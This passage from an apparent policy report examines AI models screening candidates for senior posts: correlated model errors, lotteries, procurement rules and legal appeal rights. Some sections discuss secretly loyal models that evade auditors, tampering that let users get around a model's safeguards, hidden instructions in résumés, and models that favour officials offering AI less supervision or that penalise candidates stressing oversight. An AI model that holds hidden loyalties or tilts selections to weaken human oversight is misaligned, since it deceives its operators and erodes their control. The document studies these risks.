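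All this happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The data included jobs up to director level, though few boards or ministries would ask a candidate to play these games. Five of the 34 management positions with enough data had disparities past the threshold for Black applicants. But only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the disparities don't show how the models treated equally able people.

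### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that buying from different suppliers does less to prevent a monoculture than institutions might expect. They looked at how 71 language models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

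The researchers then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job.

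Choosing a leader partly means forecasting how someone will perform, so forecasting errors may be more relevant than exam errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested language models as judges, found that using judges from different model families did not reliably make their errors more varied.

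Agreement can also mean that the models are right. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of their ten models, each from a different developer, would usually call back the rival instead. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more for reasons other than demographic bias. The most likely reason is that they had become better at matching people's qualifications to the job. But 20.1% of the older candidates were excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. Using models from ten developers would have done little to protect a 55-year-old.

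### Using several models

A single institution could screen each candidate with several models in case one makes a mistake. But combining their answers by majority vote can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote those that were right.

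Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on nine of them the difference was at most about two questions in 100.

For a shortlist, an institution might do better to drop the vote and pass anyone whom at least one model ranks near the top. With three models and five places for each, the list would have between five and 15 names. It would include good candidates whom only one model ranked highly. But people would have more files to read, including those of some weak candidates whom one model had ranked too highly.

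Hedden and Raghavan suggest that every institution could use the same combination of many algorithms, which could match or beat a system where each institution uses a different algorithm. They are unsure whether this is practical. Every institution would also share the combination's remaining errors, so it would improve accuracy without giving a rejected candidate a second chance.

A central personnel office could use its purchasing rules to require agencies to use different models, but this would probably do more harm than good if it forced some agencies to use worse ones. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers made the best hires when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models agreed with one another more than models in a random mixture did.

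### Different criteria and separate human routes

Two institutions can also get different results from the same supplier by asking for different things. The pymetrics models show this is possible: they were based on different groups of employees, and nobody in the simulation failed all of them. An energy regulator and a central bank need different people, so criteria that reflect this shouldn't reduce accuracy, but a department that invents criteria just to be different would choose worse people.

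Departments usually write their own job requirements, but they may copy a template or ask the same chatbot to draft them. An appointments commission could require the panel to write its criteria first, without AI. There is no good evidence yet on how much this would make language models' results vary, since the models may apply the same preferences whatever the criteria.

Another option is to reserve a few shortlist places for people a human panel picks without seeing the model's scores. The panel doesn't have to be as accurate as the model. In the example of the two regulators, a panel paired with an algorithm was most likely to find the best candidate, even though the panel was the weaker judge. The closest real evidence comes from the Danish recruiters, whose selections became more balanced when they searched beyond the AI's list.

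Selection could become much less accurate if people, rather than the tool, filled too many of the places. In the data Li and colleagues studied, the applicants the models picked for interview would have been about three times as likely to be hired as those recruiters picked. The panel should also read open applications, because relying on nominations would favour people with connections. A legislature or a central appointments body would probably have to require institutions to fill some places through the panel, since each institution does better for itself by using the more accurate tool.

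Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a version that needs fewer resources, for a committee filling two similar posts. After making its first choice, the committee can meet again and rank the remaining candidates from scratch instead of appointing the runner-up. Under many of the conditions they studied, this makes the second appointment better on average. Running the same model again on the same files wouldn't help, because it would mostly repeat the first ranking.

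### Random choice among qualified candidates

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose a weighted lottery in which each qualified person's chance is proportional to their score. Suppose two finalists are equally good and should both score 0.80, but a model preference gives one of them 0.85. If the institution always picks the top scorer, that finalist gets the post every time. In a weighted lottery, the same finalist gets it 51.5% of the time, so the preference still gives a slight advantage but no longer decides the result.

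A lottery also helps when many institutions share a tool. If ten posts each drew lots independently and a qualified candidate had a 20% chance in each draw, her chance of getting none of them would be 11% again, even though every post used the same scores.

Jain and colleagues give two reasons for drawing lots. The first comes from the philosopher John Broome, who argues that when several people have a claim to something scarce, fairness requires giving each of them a chance, with a greater chance for stronger claims. Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may instead require giving it to whoever has the strongest claim. For powerful posts, the public's interest in good leaders seems more important than fairness to the candidates. The second reason is that scores are uncertain, so always following them means making the same mistakes about the same people. This argument applies better to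 powerful posts, because the public also loses when institutions repeatedly overlook an able person.

If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a lottery weighted by score selects someone with a score of 0.81 on average, when the institution could have chosen the candidate with 0.9. This makes the selection worse if the scores are accurate, but not if the differences between them are just noise. An institution should therefore draw lots only among people it can't reliably tell apart.

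Some schools and medical schools have used lotteries to admit students, and hospitals have used them to allocate Covid-19 treatments. Those cases don't show how well a lottery would choose an ambassador. Ministers would probably resist a lottery for the final choice but might accept one for part of the shortlist, with eight places going to the top scorers and two drawn from everyone else who meets the requirements. The law that creates a post could set this rule. Anyone appointed from the two random places would provide some evidence about people the model would have rejected.

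### How Venice mixed lots with votes

The Republic of Venice combined chance and judgement to choose its head of state, the doge, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The process began with 30 members of the Great Council, drawn by lot:

1. A second draw cut the 30 to nine, who elected 40 people.
2. A draw cut the 40 to 12, who elected 25.
3. A draw cut the 25 to nine, who elected 45.
4. A draw cut the 45 to 11, who elected 41.
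5. The 41 elected the doge, who needed at least 25 votes.

Lots chose the people who would elect the next group, never the doge directly, which made it hard for a powerful family to know whom to bribe or threaten. The votes between draws required large majorities. For example, each of the first 40 needed the support of seven of the nine electors. A faction with 60% of the council would have held seven or more of those nine places only about 23% of the time, so it would usually have needed some rivals' support.

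The system lasted for more than five centuries, though Venice's stability had many other causes. But from the end of the 13th century, membership of the Great Council was largely hereditary, so the lots spread influence among noble families without letting anyone else in. A lottery among candidates whom a screening model has already approved would likewise exclude everyone the model had rejected.

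In a modern version, a government could approve several models of similar quality and draw one at random for each competition. This would reduce accuracy only slightly, and no single supplier's model would score every candidate for high office. The draw would achieve much less if the approved models all made the same mistakes.

### Does any law require variety?

No law or public institution appears to require employers or governments to use different screening tools from one another. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act treats AI used in recruitment as high-risk, but neither limits how many institutions can rely on the same model. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending, but they don't support it.

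Bommasani and colleagues recommend a milder step, which is for government agencies to monitor how common shared algorithms are in hiring. Counting suppliers would not be enough, because models from different companies can reject the same people. Bone and colleagues want regulators to use standard tests to measure how closely different firms' biases match. This could involve running the same candidate files through each firm's tool.

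The US government wants many more agencies to use eVetting, a shared service for security vetting. This makes sense because people with similar records should get similar decisions wherever they apply. But one badly written rule in the service could delay the same people at every agency that uses it.

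## Could someone steer the tool on purpose?

The preferences described so far mostly arise by accident, so a new model can reverse the old one's preference, and the preferences of different tools can partly cancel out. Someone who steers a tool deliberately can target the posts that matter most and restore the preference whenever the model changes. There is no good public evidence that anyone has secretly altered a screening model to influence who gets a powerful post, but several kinds of people could try, and some would need very little access.

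### Leaders who set the criteria

An institution's own leaders could steer a language model through its instructions alone. A personnel director could tell it to rank candidates by their commitment to the president's agenda, or could ask for "alignment with our mission" and leave the model to interpret the phrase. Steering a statistical model takes more effort, because the leaders would have to change its training data, for example by including only people their own party had appointed.

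Selecting candidates by their politics can be legitimate for political posts but generally not for career ones. Officials have done it for career posts without AI. In 2008 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that political aides had considered candidates' politics when filling career jobs, including immigration judgeships. The aides had searched for candidates' names alongside words such as "republican", "abortion" and "gun".

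AI could greatly increase the scale of such searches. Suppose 100,000 people apply for political jobs, and reading one applicant's old posts takes 20 minutes. A staff of 30, the size of Trump's first-term personnel office, would need more than six months, while a language model might need days. The model would also apply the criterion to every file, whereas some officials might quietly ignore an order they disliked. Leaders could also deny the search more easily, because the panel that receives the shortlist may sincerely believe the software ranked people on merit.

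On the other hand, AI may make steering easier to prove. A private word with a panel chair usually leaves no trace, but an instruction to a model is written down. An investigator could read it, delete the suspicious sentence and run the model again to see who would have made the shortlist without it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* makes a similar argument about bias in general. In the Justice Department case, the aides' search terms became part of the evidence against them.

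This works only if the institution keeps the instruction and hands it over. Democracy Forward, a legal group following the unconfirmed reports of AI monitoring of federal staff, sent dozens of records requests to more than ten agencies. It asked for, among other things, the instructions given to AI systems in personnel matters, and reported that it was still waiting for a meaningful response. A careful leader could also speak privately to whoever writes the instruction, so that it contains only a neutral-sounding criterion.

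### Vendors and AI developers

A developer controls how a model is trained, and a vendor that builds on someone else's model can add standing instructions that the client never sees. Either could make the tool favor certain candidates for many clients at once, and those clients would see only plausible scores and reasons. A company might want regulators who are friendly to its industry, or officials who tend to renew its contracts.

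Researchers call the most worrying version a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. In experiments, researchers have trained such loyalties into publicly downloadable models, and auditors who could examine only the models' answers failed to find them.

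There is less real-world evidence. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that one person's opinions can influence a widely used product, but not that anyone planned it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally. The example also involved political questions, not the selection of candidates.

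*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident. One reason is that a person who corrupts one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its rivals' models, so a government can have several models check one another. Another is that few people are in a position to benefit. The post estimates about 25 high-priority suspects, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders at the leading AI companies.

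Both defences are weaker for screening. Models from different companies already rate candidates differently for ordinary reasons, so a small planted preference could look like another ordinary difference. The list of suspects is also less useful if the preference is for a kind of person, such as graduates of one military academy, rather than a named individual. According to the post, catastrophic harm is likely only once AI can do something like automate AI research, but a model could move a few names up a shortlist without that ability.

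### What developers' own policies forbid

Developers set some limits on screening in their usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions about employment or national security without human review. They also forbid profiling people to infer sensitive attributes, which could cover a program that reads applicants' posts to work out their politics. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats résumé screening and hiring tools as high-risk and requires a qualified person to review the output. But this requirement applies to consumer products, not to dealings between businesses, so it may not cover a ministry's internal tool.

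A personnel office could probably meet the review requirements by having someone approve each shortlist, even though the experiments on human review suggest that this person would often follow the model. The developer may also have trouble finding out how the office uses the model, particularly if the office bought it through another company.

Governments have pushed back against such limits too. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause that would have barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a contractor's discretionary policies. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the agency removed this provision in June. If the provision had stayed, a vendor could not have relied on its own policy to stop an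 agency from using its AI system to rank civil servants by loyalty.

The Pentagon had a similar dispute with Anthropic, which reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. A developer that holds a government to its usage policies may therefore risk losing that government as a customer, though this dispute was not about screening candidates.

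### Governments that dictate what models say

A government can also influence a model openly by setting conditions for buying it. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The White House budget office (OMB) explains how to apply them in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

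The rule would forbid a developer from secretly training a screening model to prefer one party's supporters. Its exception would let an official tell the model to prefer them, because the official is the user who asked for the judgement. The rule therefore doesn't stop the people who can most easily steer the tool, though other laws may forbid the request.

The rule covers language models that agencies buy, including those inside other software, so it should apply to a tool like the State Department's StateChat. It doesn't cover the Army's AutoCSL, a statistical model that the Army built itself. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

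Agencies must obtain documents from the vendor, such as its usage policy and a summary of how it trained and tested the model. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, for example on paired questions about political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. But the memo doesn't call for tests of how models rank people, and a model that answers political questions evenly could still rank one party's candidates higher.

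Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves without requiring independent tests. The memo also tells agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the main developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation belongs to a coalition that considers xAI's model Grok "neither objective nor neutral". She points out that the government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform for more than three million military and civilian staff. If officials enforced neutrality only against models whose politics they disliked, the rule would become a way to steer models.

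The wording of later contract rules leaves some room for that. GSA's final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, drops the list of principles but reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says people could interpret "ideological" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause is less open to political abuse than earlier drafts, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

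The Pentagon issued its own contract templates the day after GSA's clause took effect. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the product and its risks, but compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A vendor that wants these contracts has a reason to adjust its model to what current officials regard as neutral. Unless it makes a separate version for the government, its other customers would get the adjusted model too.

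### Intruders and insiders

Secretly altering a large language model usually requires access to its training data or to the systems that train and run it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider foreign states, company insiders and terrorist groups as possible attackers. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher working alone tampered with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 so that users could get around its safeguards. The case did not involve hiring, but it shows that an outsider can alter a deployed model.

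Banerjee and Aarne consider general political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. That is reasonable for a model that praises one government in all its answers, but the tests might miss a preference that appears only when the model compares candidates for senior posts.

An insider who can edit the instructions, the stored files or the final scores could move a candidate up the list without touching the model or knowing anything about AI. A good log would record who made the change, as it would for a forged paper file. A foreign intelligence service could gain more from a small change to a shared clearance rule than from helping one recruit, because the change might make later recruits easier to place too. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

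### Candidates who write for the model

Candidates control part of what the model reads, though they can't change the model itself. They can write their application with the model that will probably screen them, to take advantage of its preference for its own writing. They can also remove a sentence about checking AI's work, since the models that Mao and colleagues tested penalised caution. Some job applicants have even hidden instructions to the model in their résumés. A reviewer who inspects the file may find hidden text, but ordinary tailoring looks much like good writing.

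For many senior posts, other people write most of the candidate's file, so they can tailor it to the tool. An Army rater who learned which phrases AutoCSL scores highly could use them for a favourite officer. The Army limits how many officers a rater can put in the top box, but limiting praise in a written narrative is much harder. Raters could also tailor narratives to human boards, but a board can notice when every narrative starts to sound the same and give the phrases less weight. AutoCSL would keep scoring them highly until someone retrained it.

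Tailoring to the model would have the most effect on who holds power if an organised group, such as a party faction or a network of former officers, worked out what the model rated highly and coached only its own members.

### A model with aims of its own

More speculatively, a model could favour people who suit its own aims, such as officials who would give AI systems more authority or less supervision. The experiments on screening models don't establish that models do this.

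Training could also produce goals that nobody intended. The evidence that best fits this possibility is Mao and colleagues' finding that all seven models marked down candidates who stressed human oversight of AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that such goals might arise in several companies' models at once, in which case comparing the models with one another would be a poor check.

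A simpler explanation is that writing about jobs tends to praise enthusiasm for new technology, and the models learned to do the same. Self-interest also doesn't fit every result, since Gemini 3 Flash preferred neutral users of AI to open enthusiasts. Any benefit to a model from steering appointments would also take years to arrive, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it. The model would therefore need to care about later models, or about AI in general. The hypothesis would look stronger if the penalty for caution were larger for posts that supervise AI than for similar posts that don't.

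The effect on policy could be much the same whether the model had aims or just repeated a habit of its training text.

### Appointments and the concentration of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, and that advanced AI could do the work instead. They are concerned about AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

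If leaders' need for officials' cooperation is a safeguard, loyalty screening could weaken it before AI replaces anyone, by removing the officials most likely to refuse an illegal order. Once AI did most of the work, it would matter less who held ordinary posts and more who held the few posts that control the AI. Having several companies' models check one another might expose a secret loyalty in one of them, but it would not stop a loyalty test that leaders had written into the models' instructions, because all the models could follow it.

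Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it, as existing trends and incentives continue and AI takes over more of the work. Screening could speed this up if models kept selecting officials who delegate more to AI, and those officials then bought more AI for screening. Nobody has measured such a feedback loop in a real government.

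In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise and fight back. Screening offers small examples of this. Army leaders restored the intelligence officers whom AutoCSL had left out, and the diplomats' union demanded figures on the essay scorer. But the union had gone years without knowing about the software, and people can't organise against a preference they don't know about. An open loyalty test is therefore more likely to provoke resistance than a slight, steady tilt in the rankings.

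## Can a rejected candidate find out why and appeal?

A candidate can't contest a screening model's preference unless she knows that someone used the model on her. She also needs reasons she can check, and somebody with the power to change the result. US law seldom provides all three for powerful posts. This is roughly the position in late 2026:

| Setting | Told that AI was used? | Given reasons? | Who can change the result? |
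|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | No general duty | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | An agency panel or hearing, rarely a court |
| Federal civil service | No general duty | Limited | The agency, or a discrimination tribunal or court |
| Officer promotion | No general duty | No | A special board, for serious errors |
| Political appointment | No general duty | No | Usually nobody but the person choosing |
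| Executive job | In some states | Partly, in Colorado from 2027 | A court, if there was discrimination |
| Board seat | Probably not | No | Shareholders, by backing a rival |

Apart from the state rules on executive jobs, most of these rights are older than AI screening, so it is often unclear how they apply to a model's score.

### Security clearances

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine refit base in a job that required a security clearance. The Navy denied him one because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because he lacked it. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears cases brought by federal employees. The Court held that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but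 not whether the denial was right.

Courts would probably show the same deference to a denial that began with a wrong automated alert. Federal appeals courts have mostly applied *Egan* to discrimination claims too. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), one of them made a narrow exception for claims against employees who knowingly give the security office false information. A software error alone wouldn't meet that standard, but the exception might cover an official who passed on an alert he knew to be false.

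An executive order from 1995 entitles people who are denied a security clearance, or have one revoked, to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to reply. They can appeal within the agency to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of defence contractors can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge. An agency head can withhold the order's procedures in a particular case to protect national security. Walsh and colleagues note that appeal deadlines vary by agency.

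These procedures work best against factual errors. An applicant can show that a debt belongs to someone with the same name. But she may never learn that software ranked the debt as the most worrying item in her file, or that a risk score sent her case to a slower queue. Agencies generally don't allow appeals when they refuse an interim clearance, although she could lose a post that someone wants to fill quickly because of the delay. An employer also has to sponsor her for a clearance, so if it drops her before the agency decides, there is no denial to appeal.

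A recent dispute concerns how far a president can bypass these procedures. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several named people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In December 2025 a federal district judge temporarily blocked the order as it applied to Zaid, who had not received the usual individual review. The government appealed. If higher courts accept the judge's reasoning, clearance holders will have a firmer right to proper procedure, but judges still won't decide who is trustworthy.

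### Federal jobs and military promotions

Kupor's August 2026 hiring memo does not require agencies to tell applicants that they used AI, and it creates no right that an applicant could enforce in court. It does require agencies to keep the existing ways of reconsidering a finding that someone is ineligible. This helps an applicant whom the software wrongly marks as lacking a required degree, but not one whom it accepts as eligible and ranks 40th out of 200.

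Under the White House budget office's rules for high-impact AI, agencies must offer timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. But this duty doesn't apply if the agency decides that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision, so an applicant's access to an appeal depends on an internal classification she may never see. If officials followed the AI closely but the agency decides it was not a principal basis, she loses the appeal when she most needs it.

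A rejected candidate could still complain of discrimination. Applicants for federal jobs normally have 45 days to contact an agency counsellor, though the agency must extend the deadline if they could not reasonably have known about the decision.

Military officers have a stronger remedy for some errors but less access to the reasons for a decision. Federal law keeps promotion boards' proceedings secret, even from courts. An officer can ask for a special selection board if the original board missed her through an administrative error or made a serious mistake about her record. If software ever screened officers for promotion and left out a whole branch, as AutoCSL once did with military intelligence, that would probably count as one of these errors. If the software slightly preferred infantry officers' phrases, that would be much harder to fit into either category, and she would have trouble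 finding evidence of it.

The special boards cover promotions, whereas AutoCSL selects officers to compete for command. An officer it left out could ask the Army's records-correction board to remedy an "error or injustice", but she would first have to show that one had occurred. Diplomats, similarly, can file a grievance about false or missing material in their evaluations, but not about a selection board's judgement of how they compare with their colleagues.

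### Political appointees

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, excludes elected state and local officials from its definition of "employee", along with their personal staff, the policy-level officials they appoint and their immediate advisers on the powers of the office. So if a governor's screening model marked down a candidate for policy adviser because she was a woman, she could not use Title VII to contest her rejection.

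Congress partly closed this gap in 1991 with the Government Employee Rights Act. It lets those staff and appointees, and applicants for their jobs, complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) within 180 days. They can get an administrative hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. The act bans discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and some other traits, but not political views. A governor could therefore lawfully use a model that ranks advisers by loyalty, but not one that ranks women lower because of their sex.

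Title VII covers many political jobs in federal executive agencies. But it's hard to imagine a court ordering a president to nominate a particular ambassador, since the Constitution gives presidents the power to nominate. The Supreme Court also allows officials to choose people by party where affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well.

New rules on AI can keep the exclusions of the older laws they amend. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. This duty is in the state's Human Rights Act, whose definition of "employee" leaves out elected officials' immediate personal staff and the principal administrative officers of government bodies. Someone applying to head a state agency may therefore have no right to the notice that an applicant for a clerk's job there would get.

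### Executives and the new state rules

A chief executive is normally an employee, so discrimination law protects candidates for the job much as it protects other applicants. Some states are adding rights specific to AI. The most detailed are in Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier law that never came into force.

A company covered by the Colorado law must give notice before it uses software that materially influences a hiring decision. If it rejects the candidate, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The candidate can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. She can also correct factual errors, but she can't demand a correction to an opinion, a prediction or a score. The company doesn't have to tell her why her score was low.

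She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. This is a demanding definition, but companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that has already signed a contract with its new chief executive could argue that reopening the search is commercially unreasonable.

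The law also leaves room for dispute about how search firms work:

- It exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, provided they produce no score, ranking or inference that materially influences the decision. A summary can still affect who is chosen.
- It exempts "search". Lawmakers probably had search engines in mind, but a firm might argue that the word covers software that looks for executives.
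- A company can give notice by posting it where candidates will come across it, such as on an application page. An executive who never applied for the job would have no reason to visit that page.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one extra employee. Candidates can still sue under existing discrimination law.

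Rules elsewhere are patchy, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), an overview by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Connecticut will require notices starting in October 2027. Starting in January 2027, California's privacy rules will require more disclosure, and in some cases a way to opt out, when software replaces human decision-making in hiring. A company may fall outside those rules if a human chooses from the software's shortlist. Texas forbids using AI with intent to discriminate, which does little about unintended preferences. Illinois proposed detailed rules on what its notices must contain, then withdrew them in June 2026.

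Colorado's law could still face a challenge in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier version, with support from the US Justice Department, and may renew its request to block enforcement once the state finalizes its rules. The main draft bill in Congress, though, would leave states free to regulate how employers use AI.

### The suits against Workday and Eightfold

*Mobley v. Workday* may settle whether a rejected applicant can sue the company that made the screening software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 the court let him argue that Workday was legally responsible as an agent of the employers that used its tools. Workday denies discriminating, and says its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

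Much of the argument has been about disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it unjustifiably disadvantages one group. The theory suits cases about screening models because applicants need not prove that anyone intended the result. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants from across the country to join the age claim. Workday replied that job applicants cannot use the theory under federal age law, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The judge rejected the argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the question could remain open for some time.

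Private suits matter more now that the federal government has stopped helping with such claims. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump told it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

In June 2026 the judge ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs its tools from California. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because it went beyond the changes she had allowed to the complaint (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*), but the claims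 for Black applicants remain.

The plaintiffs may have to produce much of the evidence themselves. In May, a magistrate judge held that lawyer-client privilege can protect bias tests Workday ran at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed.

In January 2026 two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, alleging that it had secretly gathered data such as social media profiles and location and used it to score applicants from 0 to 5. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a claim that does not require proof of bias. If the scores are consumer reports, applicants would have a right to be told about the report, to give or refuse permission for it, to be notified before an employer rejects them because of it, and to dispute errors.

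Eightfold replies that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers from outside sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The judge heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote its overview.

A win for the applicants could help candidates for senior jobs more than a win against Workday would. As Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains, the act covers information about a person's character and general reputation, which is much of what a search firm reports to a board. It also requires an employer to get the person's permission before obtaining the report, so an executive who hadn't applied might learn that a company was considering her. But the act exempts some reports that recruiters prepare with a candidate's consent, and it defines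 employment purposes in terms of hiring or keeping someone "as an employee".

### Directors

Laws that protect only employees and job applicants may not help people who want to join a board. Outside directors supervise the company's managers and usually aren't employees. The Supreme Court's test for who counts as an employee, set out in *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates v. Wells* (2003), depends on how much control the organisation has over the person, and outside directors normally exercise control rather than being subject to it. Colorado's law also covers only posts that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. A candidate who suspects race discrimination might use an older federal law on contracts, which doesn't require the person to be an employee, but there is no equally general option for age or sex discrimination.

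Shareholders can learn somewhat more than the candidates can. US securities rules have long required listed companies to describe how they identify and evaluate board nominees, and to disclose the role of any third party they pay to help. A company that pays for software to rank possible directors may therefore have to disclose this, although the rules don't mention AI and a general description could reveal very little.

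### The position in Europe

EU data protection law gives rights to anyone whose personal data an organisation uses, whether or not they count as an employee. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When the article allows such a decision for a contract or with the person's consent, they can have a human intervene and can contest the decision.

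Article 22 may apply even when a person makes the final choice, although it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores for banks, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking that effectively determines a minister's shortlist could fall under Article 22 even though the minister makes the appointment. The candidate would have to show how much weight officials gave to the ranking, which is hard to do from outside.

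In February 2025, the Court ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a contract costing about €10 a month by an Austrian phone company after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For a language model, changing the data and seeing whether the result changes would be more informative than asking the model to explain itself, since its stated reasons may leave out what changed the decision. Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but an authority or court must weigh those secrets against the person's rights.

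The EU's AI Act will add rights that apply even when a human makes the decision. Organisations will have to tell candidates when they use a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or promotion. Candidates who are seriously harmed by the decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role, but the act does not itself let them overturn the decision. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

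It is uncertain whether these rights will extend to the most senior posts. The act lists recruitment under a heading about employment, workers and access to self-employment, but doesn't say whether that includes ministers' appointees or company directors. In other areas of law, the Court has treated some directors as workers. In *Danosa* (2010), it held that a board member could be protected as a worker against dismissal during pregnancy if she was paid and worked under another body's supervision. A political adviser could probably meet that test. An independent regulator might not, because nobody is supposed to direct her work.

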